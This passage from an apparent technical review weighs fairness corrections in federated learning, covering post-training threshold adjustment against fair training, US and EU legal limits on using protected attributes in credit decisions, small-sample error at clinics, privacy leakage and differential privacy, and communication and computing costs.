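Small groups can fare badly even in a large dataset. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) applied six later corrections to a model that predicts which students will complete their programmes, using 168,550 records from an Ontario college. The corrections moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the differences between groups, and small, marginalised groups remained poorly served. Two of the corrections favoured groups that were already better off, because the implementation used group size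 as an indicator of disadvantage. The study didn't test a training-time method, so it doesn't show that retraining would have done better.

The base model may be the largest difference between the pooled and federated experiments. On all five census tasks, Cruz and Hardt's best scores came from gradient boosting, chosen from 1,000 trained models. FedAvg can't average decision trees the way it averages network weights, and 1,000 training runs would be impractical in a federation. The federated experiments on Adult mostly use logistic regressions or small networks, some trained for only 10 or 20 rounds. On the census income and insurance tasks, no model based on logistic regression came close to the best balance of accuracy and fairness. FRAPPÉ's proof also assumes that the base model has reached the minimum of its training loss, and a federated model that stops early has not reached it.

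Unprocessing would let a network check whether its base model is limiting its results. If it has trained one model with FedAvg and another with FedFB, it can choose new group thresholds for both without any fairness limit and compare their accuracy on held-out records. If the FedFB model is clearly more accurate, fair training has produced better scores, and the network should correct those. If the two are about equal, as in the hospital example with sex and the X-ray sign, the network should correct both to the gap it wants before choosing between them.

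## Three situations in which a later correction is barred or unreliable

Cruz and Hardt set a separate threshold for each racial group, so the decision depends partly on a person's race. That works in an experiment on census data, but many organisations are not allowed to use race in decisions, and others have too few patients in a group to set its threshold reliably.

### A lender that may not use race or sex

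Suppose several banks use FedAvg to train a model that predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan. They approve everyone with a score of at least 0.50. Among applicants who would repay, the banks approve a smaller share of women than men, so one bank closes this equal opportunity gap by lowering the women's threshold to 0.45. That bank now gives a woman with a score of 0.47 a loan that it would deny to a man with the same score.

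Corrections differ in when they need to know the applicant's group:

| Correction | Needed for each decision | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Post-FFL, local random flipping | Yes | Yes, to fit the probabilities |
| LoGoFair, FedFACT after training | Yes | Yes, to fit the thresholds |
| FairFed, FedFB, FCFL, FedFACT during training | No | Yes, in every round |
| Last-layer retraining | No | Yes, at each client |
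| FRAPPÉ | No | Yes, for some records |

The "no" entries apply when the model itself doesn't take the group as an input. Duan and colleagues cite the principle that age, race and gender should not influence a physician's decisions, yet Post-FFL uses such an attribute to decide whether a clinic keeps a prediction.

In the United States, the bank's lower threshold for women is almost certainly illegal under Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* forbids lenders to consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction", unless the law permits or requires it. The bank's good purpose is unlikely to help, because under *§ 1002.4 General rules*, treating applicants differently on a prohibited basis is illegal even without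 a conscious intent to discriminate. One of its examples is a lender that relaxes its standards for a nonminority applicant but not for a similarly situated minority applicant.

Age is a partial exception. A statistically sound scoring system may use age to predict repayment if age doesn't count against applicants aged 62 or over, and any system may favour them. A bank could therefore lower the threshold for these applicants to close a gap, but it couldn't raise it if the model favoured them.

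A bank that wants to correct the model during training must first know its applicants' sex or race, and the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* generally forbids it to ask. Lenders must collect this information for monitoring when the applicant's home secures the loan. They may also ask for it in a self-test of their compliance if they tell applicants that answering is optional. A bank could use the answers to measure the gap between groups. But § 1002.6 bars lenders from considering self-test information when they evaluate creditworthiness, and retraining the scoring model on it might count as doing so, though none of these sections mentions model training.

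An attribute-blind model can also learn to recognise the group from other features. FRAPPÉ's adjustment on Adult correlated with marital status, and Regulation B requires lenders to judge married and unmarried applicants by the same standards. The CFPB commentary allows neutral criteria unless they act as proxies for a protected characteristic and the lender chose or applied them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on that basis. A fairness penalty is meant to change how many people in each group get loans, so a rejected applicant could argue that the lender used proxies with this intention. The lender could reply that the penalty only changes how training weighs errors. The commentary doesn't settle the question, so not using group membership to make decisions makes a correction easier to defend but doesn't guarantee that it's legal.

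US credit law also gives lenders less reason to correct their models than it did a year ago. Regulation B used to include an "effects test", under which a neutral practice could be illegal if it harmed one group disproportionately and the lender couldn't justify it. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule issued in April, removed the test. Regulation B does not require equal true positive rates across groups, although Duan and colleagues chose equal opportunity partly because they believe most legal standards do. Mortgage lenders still have a legal reason to look at effects, because the Supreme Court accepted claims based on disproportionate harm under the Fair Housing Act in 2015.

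The April rule also narrowed special purpose credit programmes, which lend to people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. According to the summary on the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies.

The amended regulation took effect on 21 July 2026, and two lawsuits challenge it. The parties in the first will file arguments until 12 January 2027, according to the law blog Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and development association filed the second on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Both suits concern the effects test, the discouragement of applicants and the special programmes. Even if the plaintiffs win, lenders will still not be allowed to set separate thresholds by race or sex.

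EU data-protection law allows organisations to process "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin and health, only under specific exceptions. Sex and age are not special categories, so the ordinary data-protection rules apply to them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act, creating an exception for detecting and correcting bias. It replaces Article 10(5), which covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, and also covers deployers (organisations that use a system) and AI systems that are not high-risk. A hospital that corrects its own copy of a federated model may therefore be able to rely on Article 4a.

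The processing must be strictly necessary, and it is allowed only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The organisation must restrict access and re-use, protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation, and record why it needed the data. It must not let other parties receive or access the data. Federated learning fits this last condition well because the records stay with the client, although the article doesn't address counts calculated from them.

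The organisation must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. This suits a correction that uses ethnic origin only while the client is fitting the correction. A threshold for each ethnic group needs the ethnic origin of every new applicant for as long as the model is in use, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete. Article 4a also permits only the processing of data. Anti-discrimination law determines whether a lender may then treat two groups differently.

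These amendments are already in force, but the duties for high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring systems, don't apply until 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These duties include looking for bias in the data and correcting it. Article 4a allows such work for other systems but doesn't require it.

### A clinic with 25 ill women

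A clinic that may use its patients' sex can still have too few patients to use it well. If the model flags a share $p$ of ill women in general, and the clinic has records of $n$ ill women, the standard error of the true positive rate it measures is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a rate of 0.8, the standard error is 0.08 with 25 ill women and about 0.013 with 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many ill women, so the clinic would need 100 to reach 0.04 and 400 to reach 0.02. Healthy women don't help estimate this rate, so if one woman in five is ill, finding 400 ill women takes X-rays of 2,000 women with confirmed diagnoses.

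Suppose the clinic has 25 ill women and 1,000 ill men, and that the model's underlying true positive rate is 0.8 for both. By chance, it flags only 17 of the 25 women, or 68%. A result this low or lower occurs about 11% of the time. The clinic sees a gap of 0.12 and closes it by withdrawing 15% of the men's flags at random. Among future patients, the clinic then finds 68% of ill men and 80% of ill women. The correction has created a gap of 0.12 where there was none, and the clinic misses 120 more of every 1,000 ill men.

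It could instead reverse 37.5% of the women's negative predictions. The women's rate would then rise to 0.875 rather than the intended 0.80, leaving a gap of 0.075. The clinic would also raise false alarms for more than a third of the healthy women the model had cleared.

In both cases, the correction replaces the real gap with the error in measuring it. The standard error of the gap at this clinic is

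$$\sqrt{0.08^2 + 0.013^2} \approx 0.081$$

A clinic that always corrects the full gap it measures will typically be left with a gap of about this size, whatever the original gap was. Judged by the average squared gap, correcting helps only if the real gap is larger than about 0.08, so a clinic this small would do better not to correct a gap of 0.05.

It also can't easily check the correction. If it fits the correction on 13 of the women and tests it on the other 12, the test result has a standard error of about 0.12.

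Correcting during training doesn't solve this problem if the method relies on local gaps. FCFL would measure the gap on the same 25 women. FairFed measures it again in every round, but always on the same patients, so repetition doesn't average out the error from an unrepresentative sample.

Sharing statistics does help in estimating the global gap. Forty clinics of this size have 1,000 ill women in total, so the standard error of the network's rate is only about 0.013. FedFB uses such totals to adjust its weights, and Post-FFL's limit on the global gap also draws on every client's records. However, Post-FFL tends to make its changes where they reduce accuracy least, and a small clinic can seem to meet that condition by chance.

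For the gap at one clinic, the network's rate is precise but may not apply. Older equipment or sicker patients could make the clinic's true rate different. A standard statistical remedy is partial pooling, which takes a weighted average of the local rate and the network's rate. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the clinics' true rates, the local rate should get the weight

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \mathrm{SE}^2}$$

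With $\tau = 0.05$ and a standard error of 0.08, the weight on the local rate is 0.28. A clinic that measured 0.68, in a network with a rate of 0.80, would estimate its true rate as 0.28 × 0.68 + 0.72 × 0.80 = 0.77. The apparent gap shrinks from 0.12 to 0.03, so the clinic would probably not correct the model. The typical error of this estimate is about 0.04, half that of the local rate.

Sharing helps much less if the clinics differ a lot. With $\tau = 0.15$, the local rate gets a weight of 0.78 and the typical error is still 0.07. Partial pooling needs only two counts per group from each clinic, the number of ill patients and the number flagged. However, Post-FFL, LoGoFair and Zhou and Goel's local correction don't use partial pooling.

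### Two identical patients, two answers

Post-FFL produces what Duan and colleagues call a "randomized model". In the earlier example, the hospital withdrew one in eight of the men's flags at random. If two men have identical X-rays and the model flags both, the chance that they get different answers is 2 × 0.875 × 0.125, or 22%. In the local flipping example, where the hospital kept 78% of the men's flags, the chance is 34%.

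The main objection is that a decision about a patient should depend on something about that patient. A doctor has no medical reason to give a man for withdrawing his flag. If the hospital makes a new draw each time someone submits the scan, a patient can also get a different answer by asking again.

Random draws also make the correction less precise. Suppose the model flags 80 of 100 ill men and the hospital withdraws each flag with a probability of one in eight. It withdraws 10 flags on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, so the men's true positive rate varies by about 0.03 from the draws alone. If the model flags 20 of 25 ill patients, the same correction makes the rate vary by about 0.06. A small clinic's gap would therefore change from year to year even if its probabilities were exactly right.

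Lotteries can be fair, but that is a poor defence of random flipping in diagnosis. If ten people have equally strong claims to five places in a treatment programme, a draw gives each the same chance, while a fixed rule such as alphabetical order always favours the same people. But a pneumonia flag usually isn't scarce in this way, and Post-FFL doesn't restrict its draws to people with equal claims.

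The hospital could prevent repeated draws by calculating the random number from the patient's identification number. The same patient would then always get the same answer, but two otherwise identical patients could still get different answers.

Deterministic thresholds answer the objection better. To reduce the number of ill men it flags from 80 to 70, the hospital can raise the men's threshold until the ten with the lowest scores are no longer flagged. Two men with the same score at the same hospital then get the same answer. A man and a woman with the same score may still get different answers, and under LoGoFair so may two men at different hospitals. These thresholds satisfy someone who objects to arbitrary decisions, but not someone who objects to treating the groups differently. An attribute-blind model with a single threshold satisfies both, though it may lose much more accuracy.

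A threshold can't always produce the exact rate needed. If 20 of the ill men have a score of 0.60, any threshold flags all of them or none. The hospital can then withdraw half of the flags at that score at random. The lottery argument is much stronger here because the draw includes only patients with the same score, so the score gives no reason to prefer one over another.

Under equalised odds, however, the boundary can be wide. Suppose the model works less well for women, and the best it can do for them is a true positive rate of 0.75 with a false positive rate of 0.30. The men's scores are better and would allow a true positive rate of 0.80 with the same false positive rate. No single threshold for men gives exactly the women's rates. Hardt and colleagues' solution is to use two thresholds, for example these:

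| Men's threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Each for half of the men, at random | 0.75 | 0.30 |

The hospital flags every man with a score above 0.7 and no man with a score below 0.3. For everyone in between, it tosses a coin. This affects 30% of ill men and 40% of healthy men, so it isn't limited to a few borderline cases, and its only purpose is to make the model worse for men. Allowing a small gap can reduce the number of coin tosses or remove them, as a gap of 0.05 did in Cruz and Hardt's illustration. Most hospitals would probably find a small, known gap easier to defend than random diagnoses.

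### What group statistics reveal

Zhou and Goel object to training-time methods partly because many of them require clients to share statistics about sensitive attributes. Post-FFL and LoGoFair also require this, though only after training.

Even statistics that a client sends once can identify someone. If a clinic has records of only one woman, just one of the four frequencies it sends for women under Post-FFL is above zero, and that one reveals her diagnosis and the model's prediction for her.

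Statistics that a client sends in every round can reveal more. Suppose the clinic has one ill woman and reports its true positive rate for women in each of 20 rounds. The server knows the model from each round, so it learns how 20 models classified her X-ray, and each result narrows down what the X-ray could look like. If the clinic adds a patient between rounds, the change in its counts may reveal information about that patient. FairFed's secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing any single clinic's figures, but the totals for a small network can still reveal information about individuals.

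Differential privacy limits this leakage by adding random noise. It guarantees that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. Here, $\varepsilon$ is a privacy parameter, not a fairness limit, and smaller values give stronger protection. The standard way to protect a count is to add noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$, which is about 1.4 patients at $\varepsilon = 1$.

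Repeated messages use up this protection. If a clinic reports in 20 rounds and wants the same total guarantee, the simplest method is to use $\varepsilon = 0.05$ in each round, which raises the noise to about 28 patients. The next table shows what this does to a measured true positive rate, assuming that the number of ill women is already known:

| Ill women | Sampling error | Noise if sent once | Noise if sent in each of 20 rounds |
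|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.03 |

For the small clinic, sending the count once raises the total error from 0.08 to about 0.10. Sending it in every round makes each report useless, because the noise exceeds the whole range of possible rates. With more refined accounting and a slightly weaker guarantee, the noise grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. The noise is then about 4.5 times as large as for a single message, instead of 20 times, which is still too much for 25 patients.

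In a 2025 experiment on Adult, Duan and colleagues applied the same two privacy levels to statistics that clients send once. Noise at level 1 hardly changed the global gap, but noise at level 0.05 widened it considerably. A network that needs strong privacy therefore has good reason to prefer a correction that uses group statistics only once.

Protecting privacy during training can also make a model less fair. *Enforcing Fairness in Private Federated Learning via the Modified Method of Differential Multipliers* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Granqvist and colleagues, 2021) reports that differentially private training increased unfairness on a federated version of Adult and on a modified set of handwritten characters. The noise added for privacy makes it harder for a model to learn patterns that occur only in a small group. Adding a fairness constraint during training reduced the unfairness. Correcting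 the model later by adjusting thresholds can't restore patterns it never learned, and any new statistics about the same patients would use up more of the privacy budget.

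## Communication, computing time and the price of retraining

Papers on fair federated learning report costs in rounds, messages or seconds, and each team uses its own models and machines. Following one deployment from start to finish makes the figures easier to compare. In Zhou and Goel's chest X-ray experiment, four clients train MobileNetV2, an image network designed for phones. The standard version has about 3.5 million parameters, which take up 14 MB at four bytes each. (A yes-or-no task needs one output instead of the standard thousand. That would reduce the model to about 2.2 million parameters and the totals below by more than a third.)

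### How much data the clients exchange

Counted over all clients and in both directions, a method sends

$$\text{data} = N \times S + \text{fairness statistics}$$

where $N$ is the number of messages that carry the model and $S$ is the size of each. FedAvg needed 52 messages, so the total is 52 × 14 MB = 728 MB, or 182 MB per hospital. FairFed also needed 52. Its fairness statistics are a few numbers per hospital in each round, less than a kilobyte over the whole run. FCFL's are much larger, because each client sends a second gradient as big as the model.

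After training, Post-FFL makes a single exchange of eight frequencies and four probabilities per hospital. For four hospitals, this is 48 numbers, or 192 bytes. As with FedFACT, the method reduces the data sent only if the network already has a trained model or would otherwise train more than once.

What the clients exchange can be much smaller than the model itself. Gao, Naseri and colleagues (2026), in *Flower Hub*, describe a platform for testing federated learning, with several ready-made tasks. In one of them, five clients adapt a language model with 3.08 billion parameters to legal work. They exchange only 7.67 million adapter weights, a small add-on that they train while the rest of the model stays fixed. Applying the formula to three of these tasks and to the X-ray model, at four bytes per number, gives these totals:

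| Task | Numbers per message | Messages | One run | Nine runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting bank fraud | 10,750 | 200 | 8.6 MB | 77 MB |
| Chest X-rays | 3.5 million | 52 | 728 MB | 6.6 GB |
| Outlining brain tumours | 1.77 million | 200 | 1.4 GB | 13 GB |
| Legal language model | 7.67 million | 100 | 3.1 GB | 28 GB |

Nine runs of a small model on tabular data send less data than one run of the X-ray model. The amount of data sent is therefore a poor reason to avoid retraining the small model, although the time retraining takes may still be a good one.

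### Choosing a fairness level by trial

A network seldom knows in advance which value of FairFed's $\beta$, or which limit in FCFL, will give an acceptable balance on new patients. For Post-FFL, Duan and colleagues tried nine combinations of limits on each dataset. A method that retrains for every setting would need nine runs to try as many, which would take about 6.6 GB of communication for the X-ray model. At the 25 minutes per run that FairFed took, the nine runs would last 3 hours and 45 minutes.

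The server can solve all nine of Post-FFL's linear programs from one set of frequencies. Even if it sends every hospital all nine solutions to test on held-out patients, the exchange adds only 704 bytes to a single training run.

A careful search may need fewer than nine runs. If the gap shrank steadily as the setting became stricter, the network could start in the middle, rule out half of the remaining settings after each run, and find the right one in at most four runs, or 2.9 GB. But in Trivedi and colleagues' retest, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 1 widened the gap on Taiwan credit. Starting each run from the previous model would probably save some rounds too. Running the settings in parallel, as Zeng and colleagues did for FedFB, saves waiting time but doesn't reduce the amount of data sent.

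Two related training-time methods avoid the reruns altogether. Ye, Kou and Tang (2024), in *PraFFL*, list FairFed and FedFB among the methods whose training time grows in proportion to the number of fairness levels. PraFFL trains once and lets each client choose its level afterwards. It splits the model in two. The first part turns a record into a list of features, and the clients train it together as in FedAvg. For the second part, each client keeps a hypernetwork, which is a network that produces the parameters of another network. Its input is a pair of positive weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, that add up to one, and it learns to produce the model that minimises

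$$\max\left(\frac{L_1}{\lambda_1},\ \frac{L_2}{\lambda_2}\right)$$

where $L_1$ is the prediction loss and $L_2$ is a fairness loss based on the correlation between group and score. At the best point the two ratios are normally equal, so weights of 0.8 and 0.2 ask for a model whose prediction loss is four times its fairness loss. Minimising a weighted sum of the losses would be simpler, but it can miss part of the trade-off curve when the curve isn't convex.

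Ye and colleagues generated 1,000 models from one training run this way. But each round takes more local work, because the client trains its hypernetwork on a sample of different weights. The weights set a ratio between two surrogate losses, so a hospital that must keep its gap below 0.05 still has to measure the gap in the models it generates. In *FedFACT*'s experiments, PraFFL was less accurate and less fair than the later correction on all four datasets.

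PraFFL's hypernetworks serve individual clients. *Learning Heterogeneous Performance-Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Ye and Tang, 2025) adds a step that combines them for the whole network. After the last round, the clients send the server their hypernetworks and the features of every training record. MobileNetV2 produces 1,280 features per image, so for about 59,000 X-rays the features alone would total 300 MB. Ye and Tang say that sending features instead of raw data is a common way to reduce privacy concerns. But the server would still receive a separate list of numbers for every X-ray, and its training objective also uses the outcomes. Hospitals that joined a federation to keep patient-level data in-house would probably object.

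### More rounds, longer rounds and slow clients

Training time has several components, and a fairness method can increase any of them:

$$\text{time} = J \times T \times \Big[\max_k\,(c_k + m_k) + s\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the number of training runs and $T$ the number of rounds in each. In every round, client $k$ computes for $c_k$ seconds and spends $m_k$ seconds sending and receiving, and the server needs $s$ seconds. The formula uses the maximum over clients because the server has to wait for the slowest one.

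Tuning raises $J$, slower convergence raises $T$, and fairness checks raise $c_k$. In Zhou and Goel's experiment on Adult, FairFed was slower because it needed more rounds and its rounds took longer. More efficient code could shorten the rounds but wouldn't reduce their number.

Slow clients can leave faster ones idle. Ding, Knoll and colleagues (2026) trained a model at hospitals in Utrecht and Heidelberg to outline organs on CT scans of children with abdominal tumours (*Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation*). An epoch took 82 seconds in Utrecht and 168 in Heidelberg, which had an older graphics processor, so each round of five epochs took about 7 minutes in Utrecht and 14 in Heidelberg. If the server waited for both, Utrecht was idle for about half of every round, or nearly a full day over the 200 rounds. Utrecht could have spent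 several minutes per round on fairness calculations without delaying training, whereas the same work in Heidelberg would have lengthened every round.

### Simulated and measured networks

Most timings for fair federated learning come from simulations in which one machine runs all the clients. Sending a model then means copying it within the machine, which takes almost no time. According to Ding and colleagues, only 5.2% of published healthcare studies of federated learning are real-world implementations.

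Zhou and Goel, who simulated their clients, expected a real network to widen the differences between methods. That is likely when FairFed needs more rounds, as on Adult, but not on the X-rays, where the message counts were equal. At 1 MB per second, each hospital's 182 MB would take about three minutes to send. Adding this to both methods would raise the other method's time from 18 to 21 minutes and FairFed's from 25 to 28, so FairFed would take 33% longer instead of 39%. The exception would be a version of FairFed with secure aggregation, because its three sequential exchanges per round would add further delays.

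A constant speed is a simplification. Hayek, Murthy and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Assumptions*, ran FedAvg on six Raspberry Pis (small single-board computers) over 5G, WiFi and Ethernet. In one common 5G configuration, download speed was 80 megabits per second but upload speed was only 23. At those speeds, the X-ray model would take 1.4 seconds to download and 5 seconds to upload, compared with about 0.1 seconds each way over Ethernet. In about 70% of trials, one device was consistently the slowest. In the rest, long communication times made different devices the slowest at different times, so replacing one device wouldn't have solved the problem.

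Researchers can get closer to these conditions without building a network. *FLEET* (2025) describes a test system that imposes limited bandwidth, delays and lost packets on federated training. Gao and colleagues' platform runs the same code in simulation and on separate machines.

Measured deployments divide their time very differently. Sharma, Pajula and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption*, predicted heart attacks and heart failure from the records of about 660,000 people in four Swedish counties. Two of the four clients ran on the same platform as the server and two on commercial clouds elsewhere. *FL-Sailer* (2026) also reports a time breakdown, for a method that analyses gene regulation in single cells.

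| Federation | Local computing | Communication and other overhead |
|---|---|---|
| CT scans, two hospitals | over 97% | under 3% |
| Swedish records, neural network | 94% | 6% |
| Swedish records, logistic regression | 16% | 84% |
| Single-cell data | 20–50% | 50–80% |

The logistic regression had 11 parameters, or 44 bytes. Training took 1,181 seconds over 250 rounds, and about four seconds of each round were spent on communication and coordination. Sending 44 bytes takes almost no time, so most of those four seconds must be a fixed delay in every exchange. For small models, the number of exchanges therefore affects training time far more than the number of bytes. If each of FairFed's two additional exchanges per round also took four seconds, training would take nearly three times as long. A single Post-FFL exchange would add about four seconds, and ten rounds of LoGoFair about 40.

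The neural network took ten and a half hours to train, mostly because of one client. Stockholm had 63% of the records and trained for 142 seconds per round, while the others averaged 35 seconds and then waited. The local models had converged within the first 20 of the 250 rounds. Stopping there would have reduced the total to about 50 minutes, so it makes sense to check the stopping rule before rejecting a fairness method as too slow.

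Running times from real deployments are also noisy, which makes methods harder to compare. When Sharma and colleagues encrypted the neural network's updates, the total time rose to 17.7 hours, although encryption and decryption took only 0.02 seconds per round. A version that added noise for privacy, without encryption, took almost as long. Something else probably caused most of the increase, perhaps changes in the speed of the rented machines. Without repeated runs, a difference of a few minutes between two fairness methods would be weak evidence that one is faster.

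### Keeping a correction up to date

A hospital fits a correction to the patient records it has at the time, and later records can differ. In the earlier one-hospital example, the hospital withdrew one in eight of the men's flags because the model found 80% of ill men but only 70% of ill women. Suppose a new scanner later raises the women's rate to 80%. The model is now fair without the correction, but the hospital still withdraws one in eight of the men's flags, so it finds 80% of ill women and 70% of ill men, a gap as large as the one the correction removed.

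The hospital will notice only if it keeps comparing predictions with confirmed diagnoses for each group. With 100 ill women and 100 ill men, the standard error of the measured gap is about 0.06, so the hospital could easily miss a gap of 0.10. The network's average can hide a large gap at one client, as it did for random flipping on Adult, so each client has to check its own results. If global fairness matters, the clients also have to combine their counts.

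A model trained under a fairness limit needs the same monitoring but is harder to repair. Retraining the X-ray network requires another 728 MB of communication and the cooperation of all four hospitals, whereas a hospital that uses local correction can refit the correction alone. Post-FFL is in between, because one linear program covers every hospital and a change at one can alter the probabilities at the others.

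Refitting the correction isn't enough if the model has also become worse at distinguishing ill patients from healthy ones. The network then has to retrain anyway, and if it corrects after training, it also has to refit the correction to the new model. A network that retrains every few months therefore saves less by correcting after training, especially if it has already chosen a value of $\beta$ and doesn't need to search again.

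A change in the law may require only a new correction or a retrained model. If a regulator asks for demographic parity instead of equal opportunity, the hospitals can keep the model and solve a different optimisation problem for the correction. If a new law forbids the use of sex in decisions, they can no longer use separate thresholds for women and men, and would have to retrain the model or switch to an attribute-blind correction such as FRAPPÉ. In the EU, hospitals must delete data on ethnic origin after a correction, so they would probably have to collect it again to refit the correction.
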